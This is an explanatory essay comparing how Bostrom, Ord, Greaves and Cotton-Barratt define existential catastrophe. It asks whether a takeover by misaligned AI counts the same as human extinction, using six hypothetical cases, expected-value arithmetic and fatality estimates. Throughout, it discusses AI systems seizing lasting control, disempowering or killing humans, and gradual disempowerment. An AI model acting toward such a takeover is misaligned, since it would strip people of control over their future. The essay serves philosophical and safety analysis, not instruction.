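# Whether definitions of existential catastrophe treat AI takeover and human extinction as equivalent

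## What is being compared: extinction, takeover and three senses of "equivalent"

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends, or drastically and lastingly reduces, the value humanity's future could have. An existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. Philosophers and researchers who study emerging technologies apply the terms to dangers such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, permanent global dictatorship and advanced artificial intelligence. Human extinction is the plainest example. Most writers also count a takeover by AI systems that do not share human aims, even one that leaves people alive. Counting both as existential catastrophes does not settle whether they are equally bad, or whether preventing them deserves equal effort.

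Loose usage makes the comparison harder. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a paper on pandemics that refers to a pandemic "causing an existential risk". A pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe, but the risk exists beforehand. The same piece warns against using "existential risk" to mean only extinction risk, and against expecting every existential catastrophe to look like a disaster, since humanity could pass a point of no return slowly, without anyone noticing.

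### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Human extinction is the death of all humans with no descendants, whatever else survives. The condition about descendants matters because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, *Homo sapiens* evolving into a different species would not alone be cause for concern. She adds that physics will eventually end human life anyway, so the loss lies in dying out early. Future technology could blur the line between living and dead. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from an AI safety organisation, counts people as still alive if they agree to have their brains scanned and run as software. It counts people as dead if an AI turns them into extremely different people without their informed consent.

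In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain lasting control over the future, whether or not humans survive. Most disasters are less permanent. A pandemic or a nuclear war strikes once and would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas an AI that takes control for its own long-term purposes keeps that control and continues to reshape the world, as AISafety.info explains. Redwood Research uses a narrower definition, in which the AIs must seize effectively all power and must not have acquired it through trades with humans that the AIs largely honour.

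Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. Every takeover involves it, but it can also happen without a seizure of power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a path on which people delegate more and more decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way to take those decisions back. They do not count delegation alone as disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the systems. Disempowerment could coexist with biological survival and material prosperity. They list extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as endpoints that can overlap but are not equivalent.

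Extinction and takeover can therefore occur separately or together. A pandemic could kill everyone with no AI involved. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined both at once. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes takeover without extinction. A misaligned superintelligence might conserve *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas, while creating a future of almost no value. The paper concludes that extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe.

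Estimates of how likely a takeover is to cause extinction are guesses. Redwood Research puts the probability of literal extinction, given a takeover, at around 25 percent, and expects about half of all living people to die. About 15 percentage points of the extinction estimate come from rapid industrial expansion by the AIs, which could destroy the conditions for human life, about 4 from AIs that actively want to kill humans, and about 5 from killing that helps the takeover succeed. The figure for industrial expansion is not higher because keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to spare humans might be enough. That motive could come from the AIs' own preferences, or from trade with other beings who care about human survival. A commenter on the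 post accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction far more likely. Neither number is based on data, and Redwood describes the post as low-effort notes on a speculative topic. The reasoning does show that whether extinction follows a takeover depends on the AIs' motives and on how the takeover unfolds, so the claim that it would follow needs a separate argument.

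### Expected value, and why the question arose

To compare outcomes as uncertain as these, most of the literature uses expected value: the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that humanity faces three possible futures, a very good one worth 160 units, a mediocre one worth 50 and an empty one worth nothing, with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent. The expected value is

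0.5 × 160 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 100.

Now suppose that a catastrophe happens and the probabilities become 5, 14 and 81 percent. The expected value of the future that remains, its residual value, is

0.05 × 160 + 0.14 × 50 + 0.81 × 0 = 15.

The catastrophe has destroyed 85 units of expected value, although the very good future is still possible.

The arithmetic depends on a view about what is valuable, and ethical theories disagree about that. If the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents a vast number of good lives. Greaves notes that this conclusion is less clear on "person-affecting" theories, which tie the badness of an outcome to the people it is bad for, and on theories that give strong priority to reducing suffering. Some people think humans harm other species so much that the world would be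 better without humans. Someone with that view might not consider extinction a great loss but still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

People concerned mainly with those alive today can compare extinction with takeover fairly simply, by considering how many people die and how the survivors live. The comparison is difficult for longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the very distant future, when civilisation might have spread to other stars. Many of them treated extinction as a special case because its effects last, while the effects of most other present actions seem likely to fade. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes how their focus has shifted over the past decade from events that would kill everyone towards dangers such as an extreme concentration of power among a few people. The causes she suggests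 include better prospects for aligning AI with human aims and worries about government in the United States.

The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, gave a more basic reason. He wrote that in essentially every scenario in which AI disempowers humanity, AI still spreads to the stars, and that in most of them the human species continues; he later put the chance that it survives past 2100 at perhaps 80 percent or more. He gave less than 1 percent to an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and more than 50 percent to one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of the civilisation that descends from Earth. If he is right, work against AI takeover mostly affects who guides the future, with little effect on whether there is one. Hutchinson remains unsure how far to follow this reasoning, because she finds it hard to believe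 that people can predictably influence anything over such long periods except by preventing extinction.

### Six test cases

Six imagined cases bring out the differences.

1. A pandemic kills all humans, and other animals survive.
2. An event sterilises the Earth.
3. AIs take over, kill everyone, settle space and create nothing of value.
4. The same AIs take over and settle space, but keep a small, powerless human population alive.
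5. AIs take over and build a civilisation with much well-being, but far less than a good human-led future would contain.
6. AIs take over and create suffering on a vast scale.

Cases 1 and 2 are extinction without takeover. They may be indistinguishable to the humans who die, but they differ in what can happen afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) raises the possibility that, if other mammals survive, some species will develop intelligence and technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. That cannot happen on a sterilised Earth, and only a civilisation from elsewhere could use the resources humans left behind. In case 3 even that is in doubt, because the AIs already occupy the space a later civilisation would need.

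Cases 3 and 4 (the panda scenario) differ only in whether some humans survive. That difference matters enormously to those humans. But one small population may add very little compared with all that could happen across many star systems, so someone who accepts the longtermist way of counting could judge the two cases almost equally bad while classifying only one as human extinction.

Case 5 leaves open whether humans survive, because the value in it comes from other beings. Greaves describes a version in which an AI with no feelings of its own takes over and humanity dies out, but the AI then creates large numbers of beings with very good lives. She holds that this need not be an existential catastrophe. If there is much well-being but far less than there could have been, as in case 5, whether the outcome qualifies depends on how a definition treats partial losses. In case 6, the residual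 value is below zero, so the loss is greater than that of an empty future. Redwood Research mentions one route to somewhat negative outcomes, in which training leaves AIs with lasting preferences about humans, though it thinks these outcomes would probably be much less bad than a future optimised for suffering.

### Same category, same loss, same priority

Calling extinction and takeover equivalent can mean that they belong in the same category, that they destroy the same amount of value, or that preventing them deserves the same priority. Only the first claim can follow from a definition of existential catastrophe without further premises.

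Events that meet the same threshold for existential catastrophe can differ greatly in how much value they destroy. Suppose that an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys more than half of the future's expected value. In the numerical example, an event that leaves 15 units qualifies with a loss of 85, one that leaves nothing qualifies with a loss of 100, and one with a residual value of −200 qualifies with a loss of 300. Whether an AI takeover qualifies at all may also need an argument. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) builds the case for concern about AI in steps, and a separate, final premise states that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that one can question this premise.

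Showing that the losses are equal requires estimating how much value would remain after each event, and the two estimates rest on different judgements. If extinction left the universe empty, the only question would be whether human civilisation is better than none. After a takeover, as Forethought stresses, an AI civilisation probably continues, so calling the takeover bad in the long run means judging that civilisation worse than the one humans would have built. Someone can be confident that human civilisation is better than none without having a settled view on whether it is better than an AI civilisation.

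Priority depends on the size of the loss, but also on how likely each event is, how far a given effort would lower that likelihood, and how the effort affects futures in which no catastrophe happens. Suppose one programme lowers the probability of an extinction that would destroy all 100 units by one percentage point, and another costing the same lowers the probability of a takeover that would destroy 85 units by two percentage points. With other effects equal, the extinction programme saves 1 unit in expectation and the takeover programme saves 1.7, so the takeover programme should get the money even though takeover is the smaller loss. Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, priorities depend on whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Forethought argues that this works only if likely futures are either close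 to worthless or very good.

Sometimes the distinctions make little practical difference. Redwood Research thinks that moving from a 10 percent to a 90 percent chance of extinction given takeover should probably not change what most people do, because humans lose control of the future either way. Hutchinson observes that a pause in AI development, or good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, would help against many dangers. But a funder choosing between defences against engineered pandemics and work on keeping AI systems under control does have to compare the cases, because the first bears mainly on cases 1 and 2 and the second mainly on cases 3 to 6.

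## Bostrom and Ord: catastrophe as lost potential

Greaves observes that most of the literature defines existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. The standard definitions come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Neither says exactly what potential is, and they differ slightly over who could carry it on if *Homo sapiens* disappeared. Both points affect whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, and whether it counts for the same reason as extinction.

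### Bostrom's definition of 2002

Bostrom first classified risks by scope, from a single person to all of humankind and its successors, and by intensity, which he divided into endurable and terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A terminal harm, in his sense, either kills the people it affects or leaves them permanently unable to live anything like the lives they want. He listed permanent enslavement next to genocide as a local, terminal harm, so his category of existential risk included human survival under permanent subjection from the start.

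The definition has an extinction clause and a potential clause. The extinction clause covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life", and whether that has happened is close to a matter of fact. The potential clause covers outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of such life, so it sets conditions on both the size and duration of the loss. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but that humanity could eventually recover from it, so it would not qualify.

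He then divided existential risks into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of beings with far greater abilities and far longer lives than people have today.
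- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it covers only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, slowly and irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared.

Superintelligence that goes wrong appears twice on Bostrom's list. One of the bangs is a "badly programmed superintelligence" whose goals lead it to annihilate humankind, for example by turning the solar system into a calculating device. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put this one fourth, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. One of the shrieks is a "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. Its one-sentence entry leaves open whether anyone survives. The longer entry before it describes a person's mind, copied onto a computer, that improves itself until it dominates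 everyone else. The resulting world would reflect one egoist's preferences and could be worse than worthless.

In 2002 Bostrom separated AI that kills everyone from AI that rules, and he called both existential. But the separation does not quite follow his own wording. A bang requires the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and a superintelligence built on Earth is intelligent and originates on Earth. In the example of the calculating device, the superintelligence is still running after the last human has died, so the definition, taken literally, would not count the example as a bang. Similarly, Bostrom remarks in a footnote that if a superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely and is advanced enough to count as a form of posthumanity itself, the outcome is a shriek.

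His main example of a whimper does not require a takeover. Uploaded minds and machine intelligences can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them could drive very fast evolution. Those who spend resources on worthwhile but unproductive things, whom he calls hobbyists, would lose ground to those who don't. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would only shrink as a share of the whole. Without such rights they would probably vanish, and the activities that win out might not involve any consciousness. The result could look much like case 3, in which AIs fill space and create nothing of value, although nobody seized power. Bostrom thought that the only way to prevent this might be a single decision-maker at the highest level, and he offered a friendly superintelligence as one candidate. On his account, whether an AI in charge is a catastrophe depends on what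 it does with the future.

### The revision of 2013

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded both clauses of the 2002 definition. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an end that comes after humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential, which Bostrom calls an existential success. The definition also now includes the word "desirable", which in 2002 had appeared only in the description of one class of risk.

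The new classes depend on technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses without recovering, levels off, or collapses repeatedly. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", because it allows only a small part of the value that was available and cannot feasibly be corrected. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments ruin them. Bostrom points out that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, while those for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value.

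No entry on the 2013 list corresponds to the "flawed superintelligence" of 2002. Bostrom names machine superintelligence among the risk areas that most need research, but does not assign it to a class. The nearest example is a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and the machines lack consciousness. Such a civilisation might be very wealthy and capable, but there would arguably be nobody to benefit. He classifies this as unconsummated realisation, a subclass of flawed realisation in which humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Although the humans are gone, this is not "human extinction" in his sense, because he uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes the machines.

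Bostrom also changed his mind about whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002 he said that his category of "bangs" implicitly assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing. If not existing were better, he wrote, a collective decision to stop reproducing should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would consider fairly benign, and said that badness is not part of the definition. He added that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

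That remark only makes sense if some existential catastrophes are worse than others. Yet the same paper describes the three other classes as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, with potentially similar losses of expected value. Bostrom's reason is that all four would crush the prospects of almost every future generation. This is a good reason to put them in the same cell of the grid, but it does not measure the losses. In a footnote he sketches, but does not explore, two ways to extend the grid beyond that cell. One is for events that would also destroy the potential of the whole reachable universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings, and the other is for fates much worse than death. A takeover whose machines left no room for anyone else might come close to the first, and case 6, the takeover that creates vast suffering, belongs to the second. The definition puts these cases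 in the same category as a pandemic that kills everyone, although the extended grid could rank them as worse.

### Ord's definition

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves explains that he leaves out extinction because mentioning it would be superfluous, since humanity loses its potential if it goes extinct. She also regards the difference between Ord's "humanity" and Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" as superficial, because Ord says he means something close to the longer phrase. She concludes that the two definitions are essentially equivalent.

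Unlike Bostrom, Ord gives a reason for his account of "humanity". A second Convergence Analysis piece, on whether existential risks concern only humans, quotes a passage in which he says that animals, the environment and successors to *Homo sapiens* all matter. He considers humans central because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If they died out, he argues, the capacity to push the world towards what is good or just would disappear too. His term "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

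Ord was more specific in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book *The Precipice*. He said "Earth-originating intelligent life" is only a rough gloss, because it would also include a new intelligent species that evolved after human extinction, which he does not want to count. He would count digital successors if they could fulfil the potential humans have and realise one of the best futures open to us, but not a successor with very little value.

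Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what they lock in: extinction is a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia is a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias, he further divides them into undesired, enforced and desired dystopias, depending on whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them.

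The classes describe end states, so unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human ones, has no class of its own because it is a cause. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, out of a total of 1 in 6. The 1 in 10 figure covers catastrophes of any class. The outcome would count as extinction if AIs killed everyone and as dystopia if they kept people alive under lasting control.

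The line between extinction and dystopia is unclear when machines replace people. One of Ord's examples of a desired dystopia, quoted by Convergence Analysis, is a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. That world also has no humans, so whether case 3 is extinction or dystopia is partly a matter of emphasis, but it is an existential catastrophe either way.

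Ord dates a catastrophe with delayed effects to the point of no return. If AIs gain irreversible control and the last humans die a century later, he would date the existential catastrophe to the takeover. The deaths are a further disaster for the people who die, but they may destroy very little potential that the takeover had not already destroyed. In this sense, extinction after a takeover adds less to the catastrophe than extinction on its own would.

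### Whose potential counts

Bostrom chose the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" so that the definition would not depend on a biological species. He argues that humanity changing into another species might be very desirable, and that permanently ruling this out might itself be an existential catastrophe. By "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An AI able to take over the world would almost certainly qualify, even if it lacked consciousness or good values.

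The extinction clause does not apply to case 3, in which the AIs kill everyone and settle space, because intelligent life from Earth continues. Permanent stagnation does not apply either, because Bostrom states in a footnote that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would already be technologically mature. Only the classes that need a value judgement remain. The takeover is an existential catastrophe if the future the AIs create is dismally worse than what intelligent life from Earth could otherwise have achieved. This is easy to establish in case 3, where by stipulation the AIs create nothing of value. In case 5, where they build a civilisation with much well-being, the classification depends entirely on how that future compares with the alternative.

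A narrower reading, on which "humanity" means humans and any descendants they would willingly accept, reverses this. Case 3 becomes human extinction. Case 4, in which a few powerless people survive, becomes permanent stagnation, since those people never reach technological maturity themselves. Case 5 becomes either extinction or stagnation, however happy the AI civilisation is. A lasting takeover therefore counts as an existential catastrophe almost automatically, without any judgement about the AIs' future. The meaning of "humanity" thus determines whether "an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe" is close to true by definition or needs an argument about value. Bostrom's explicit definition commits him to the reading that needs the argument.

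Bostrom is less literal about other species. If a pandemic killed all humans and a new intelligent species later evolved, that species would plainly be intelligent life from Earth, yet Bostrom still counts the pandemic as human extinction. He notes that a successor is far from certain and might lack the qualities people have reason to value. Convergence Analysis quotes his 2009 remark that the fate of a substitute species would not strictly be part of the future of humanity. He seems to want some continuity with present humans. An AI has more of it than a newly evolved species because people make it, but a takeover AI does not share their aims. Bostrom does not say which kind of continuity matters.

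Greaves adds sentience, the capacity for experience, and reads "humanity" as short for intelligent and sentient life that originates on Earth. On this reading, a non-sentient AI that killed everyone and created no sentient beings would have caused an extinction in the full sense. Ord's condition in the interview is stricter still, because a successor must be able to realise one of the best futures. All three philosophers would call case 3 an existential catastrophe, but they judge the AIs at different points. Bostrom judges how good the AIs' future is, Greaves whether they can have experiences, and Ord whether they are worthy heirs. Greaves's claim of equivalence holds well for whether a case is an existential catastrophe, but less well for which class of catastrophe it is.

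It is also unclear whether "humanity's potential" means what humans and their heirs can achieve or how good the future can still be. Ord describes potential as the set of futures that human beings could bring about through their collective choices. Extinction shrinks that set to a single future, whatever happens without people, because there are no more human choices. A takeover that leaves people powerless shrinks it in much the same way. If the AIs go on to create something splendid, the takeover is still an existential catastrophe in the first sense, because humans and their heirs have lost their potential, but little or nothing is lost in the second.

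Convergence Analysis keeps Ord's wording but takes it to mean the destruction of the potential that humanity, or its "descendants", has to cause morally valuable outcomes. It rejects a definition based on the potential for value in the universe as a whole, and accepts that an existential catastrophe might therefore, in theory, be only mildly bad, or not bad at all, since aliens or species that evolve independently of humans might create value instead. This interpretation doesn't fully settle the case of AI, because systems that people built might be descendants, in which case the good they do would count towards that potential.

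A reader who has settled whose future counts still has to decide what makes a future desirable. Bostrom concedes that without knowing this, nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks. For example, if a large part of what makes a posthuman future desirable is that people alive today are in it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, unless medicine or cryonics had preserved most of today's population until then. He leaves the problem unresolved. The EA Forum entry gives examples of how the verdict depends on the moral theory. On classical utilitarianism, a permanent world in which everyone lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as a dystopia, since far more happiness was attainable. A world of unconscious machines, a catastrophe on many theories, might not be one on a theory that gives priority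 to preventing suffering.

*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, treats this dependence on a theory of value as a serious fault. It describes an influential approach that values a maximally advanced technological future for the enormous utilitarian value it could contain. On its account, the approach counts any failure to realise that value as an existential catastrophe and infers an overwhelming duty to prevent it. The criticism is strongest against the category of permanent stagnation, which includes every future that never reaches technological maturity, however contented its people are. It is weaker against Ord's wording, which does not mention technology.

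Bostrom's partial answer is that people may now be badly confused about what is valuable, so they have reason to preserve and improve their ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly. A situation can also count as an existential risk because it might, on reasonable reflection, be existentially bad, even if it later proves harmless. This reasoning justifies treating AI takeover as a grave risk without any detailed theory of the good, since a takeover removes people's ability to correct their mistakes. But it does not show that the outcome would be a catastrophe, because the AIs might turn out to recognise and pursue what is valuable better than people do.

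### Three readings of "potential"

Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves examines three ways to define potential, as the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, or its expected value assuming humanity acts as well as it can.

The best-future reading is the most natural, and Ord comes close to it in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he equates potential with the value of the best worlds that people could realistically bring about. On this reading, potential can fall but never rise, because a future that becomes impossible stays impossible. Greaves compares losing potential to skipping a party where you would have met the love of your life. She objects that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. You might meet the same person some other way, and even after human extinction a freak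 quantum fluctuation could in principle restore everyone atom by atom. If such possibilities count, no event destroys any potential.

A case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" raises the same problem more realistically. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans go extinct, but people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. She holds that the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, but on the best-future reading it does not, because the best future is still available.

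Some invented numbers show how the readings come apart. Suppose that before the dictatorship the best possible future is worth 160 units and the expected value is 100, with immediate extinction worth 0. The future is worth 5 units if the regime lasts, and its expected value returns to 100 if people overthrow it. After the regime takes over, the expected value is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

The best possible future is still worth 160, so humanity has lost none of its potential on the best-future reading. On the expected-value reading, it has lost about 94 percent.

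Dismissing a 1 percent chance as too unrealistic to count would require a cut-off. If the cut-off were 5 percent, a regime with a 4 percent chance of collapse would have destroyed nearly all of humanity's potential, while one with a 6 percent chance would have destroyed none. Greaves argues that any distinction between bare and live possibilities must depend on their probabilities, and that it is then more natural to use those probabilities directly. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had already proposed a definition based on expected value.

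The good-conduct reading is meant to preserve the idea that potential is about what people could do. Greaves rejects it because many feared outcomes are catastrophes precisely when people do not act well. The dictators are human, so if all of humanity followed the best course, they would give up power, and the regime would do almost no damage to potential. If the future is worth 150 units when everyone acts as well as possible, it is still worth about 150 after the dictatorship begins.

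Now replace the dictators with AIs that leave people alive, and keep the same 1 percent chance that people regain control. The best-future and expected-value readings give the same results as before: no loss on one, a loss of about 94 percent on the other. The good-conduct reading gives an answer only once it is clear whether the AIs belong to humanity. If they do not, and if human effort cannot improve the odds, the value that remains is

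0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 150 = 6.45,

so the takeover destroys about 96 percent of the potential. If the AIs do belong to humanity, as Bostrom's broad phrase suggests, then the assumption of good conduct applies to them as well. They hand back control or use it well, and the takeover destroys almost nothing. A reading on which a human tyranny leaves potential intact while an otherwise identical machine tyranny may destroy nearly all of it does not track how bad the two outcomes are.

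The readings also differ on gradual disempowerment. People might delegate most decisions to AI systems and almost certainly never take them back, though they still could. The best future would remain possible, and people would reach it if they acted well, so on two of the readings their potential is intact. But the expected value of the future may have collapsed. Convergence Analysis regards squandering one's potential as distinct from losing it, which matches ordinary speech, where a gifted person who never does anything still had potential. The expected-value reading doesn't make that distinction, but it does class the dictatorship and the takeover as catastrophes when their prospects are nearly hopeless. Greaves considers it the best reading, and concludes that it makes a definition by potential theoretically equivalent to one by expected value. She would prefer to drop the word "potential"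 from the official definition.

### How much must be lost, and for how long

Bostrom calls the required loss "drastic". Ord, in a passage Convergence Analysis quotes, says that he leaves the threshold vague, but that the greater part of our potential must be gone, with very little remaining. A loss of 60 percent would meet the first of Ord's conditions but not the second. Convergence Analysis would make the stricter condition explicit by writing "the vast majority" into the definition. It would call smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", adding that this does not make them unimportant. Greaves, discussing the same threshold in terms of expected value, suggests 90 percent but also considers 50 percent reasonable.

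Whether case 5 is an existential catastrophe depends heavily on this choice and on how potential is interpreted. With the same numbers as before, suppose that the AI civilisation is certain to be worth 45 units. The takeover has then destroyed 55 percent of the expected value and 72 percent of the value of the best future. It is an existential catastrophe on both measures at a threshold of 50 percent, only on the best-future measure at 60 percent, and on neither at 90 percent.

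Ord says that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. By this reasoning, even a pleasant AI civilisation could be an existential catastrophe, because so much more was possible.

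Both philosophers also require the loss to be permanent. Bostrom includes the word in his definition, and Greaves reports that Ord makes the requirement clear in his discussion. She tests it with an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as that from extinction, yet humanity's prospects after 2200 are unchanged. A temporary AI regime could also cause that much loss without changing humanity's later prospects. If the loss must be permanent, such an episode is not an existential catastrophe, however terrible it is. Greaves thinks the condition can help focus attention, because the cases of real concern all lower the value of the whole future,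 but what it excludes may be just as bad.

Ord allows that an existential catastrophe may leave "some remote chance of recovery", so "permanent" cannot mean that recovery is impossible. If people overthrew the dictators or the AIs after a thousand years, the takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe if "permanent" describes the prospects at the time, but not if it describes what actually happens. Greaves suggests describing such a history as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as the catastrophe was bad. This description preserves the judgement that, on the evidence available at the time, preventing the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice. Bostrom and Ord do not settle how remote the chance of recovery must be. A takeover with a 1 percent chance of reversal seems to fit clearly within their definitions, while one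 with a 30 percent chance does not.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The verdicts below assume that a human-led future would have been very valuable and that each takeover lasts. "Open" means that the definition's wording does not settle the point.

| Case | Bostrom (2002) | Bostrom (2013) | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic kills all humans, other animals survive | Yes: bang | Yes: human extinction, even if a new intelligent species evolves | Yes: extinction; a new species would not be "humanity" |
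| 2. Event sterilises the Earth | Yes: bang | Yes: human extinction | Yes: extinction |
| 3. AIs kill everyone and create nothing of value | Yes. Class open: bang by his example, shriek if the AIs count as posthumanity | Yes: flawed realisation, since the AIs are intelligent life from Earth | Yes. Class open: extinction or dystopia |
| 4. The same AIs keep a few powerless humans | Yes: shriek | Yes: flawed realisation; permanent stagnation if "humanity" excludes the AIs | Yes: dystopia |
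| 5. AIs build a civilisation with much well-being, but far less than was possible | Open: depends on what is desirable and how narrow the result is | Open: depends on whether the shortfall is "dismal" | Open: depends on whether the AIs are heirs and how much potential must go |
| 6. AIs create suffering on a vast scale | Yes: shriek | Yes: flawed realisation | Yes: dystopia |

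## Catastrophe as lost expected value

In 2015, five years before *The Precipice*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". This definition does not use the word "potential". Greaves later turned it into a formula that compares the loss from any event with the loss from human extinction. With this formula and some estimates of value, one can estimate how much worse or better than extinction an AI takeover would be.

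### Two totalitarian regimes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord start with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In their Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe and the regime is not, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before. Bostrom's definition, which is based on the loss of humanity's potential, handles this case well because that potential disappears when the regime takes over.

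In Example B, a regime similar to Greaves's dictatorship takes control, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Excluding this case would omit an event that people have the same reasons to prevent as the others, but including it fits badly with Bostrom's word "permanent" if humanity does escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. Expected value can fall by any amount, so a small chance of escape reduces the loss without eliminating it.

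Suppose that the future is worth 100 units before the regime arrives and 1 unit if the regime lasts, and that people have a 10 percent chance of escaping and getting the 100 back. Once the regime is in power, the expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9,

so the takeover has destroyed 89 percent of it. If the regime later closes off every escape, the expected value drops to 1, a loss of 91 percent of what was left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count such a sequence as two existential catastrophes. Both destroy about nine tenths of the expected value at the time, but the takeover costs 89.1 units and the closing of the escape only 9.9. If the rulers were AIs that kept people alive for a century and then killed them, the killing would likewise be a second, far smaller catastrophe.

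If people escape instead, the expected value rises from 10.9 back to 100, which makes the escape an existential eucatastrophe. The origin of life was probably one, and the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others, to the extent that they were not inevitable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Under these definitions, an attempted AI takeover that was 95 percent likely to succeed but failed would be a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe, even if nobody was hurt.

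The definition leaves "value" deliberately vague, to mean whatever people care about. In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter objected that the word is open to wildly different interpretations, and suggested that for Christians, proof that their religion was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. The objection applies to Bostrom's definition too, because "desirable future development" also depends on a theory of value. Another commenter worried that a very good but improbable future can supply much of the expected value, so losing it would count as a catastrophe even if the likely futures stayed the same. Someone replied that Bostrom has exactly this situation in mind, with a small chance of settling the galaxy accounting for much of the value.

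### Extinction as the measuring rod

Greaves first considers defining a catastrophe by the value an event actually destroys, rather than the value it destroys in expectation. On that definition, nobody could be sure just after a takeover that a catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still collapse. Trivial acts could also count as catastrophes. Helping someone across a road changes who meets whom and so who is born, and a century later one of those people might become a permanent dictator. Counting only the harm within the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami, would not help, because nearly all the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship lies in the long future that follows. Greaves thinks the definition based on actual value is reasonable but prefers one based on expected value.

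Let V be the value of the world's future, C the event in question, and X the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V after C] > α × (E[V] − E[V after X]).

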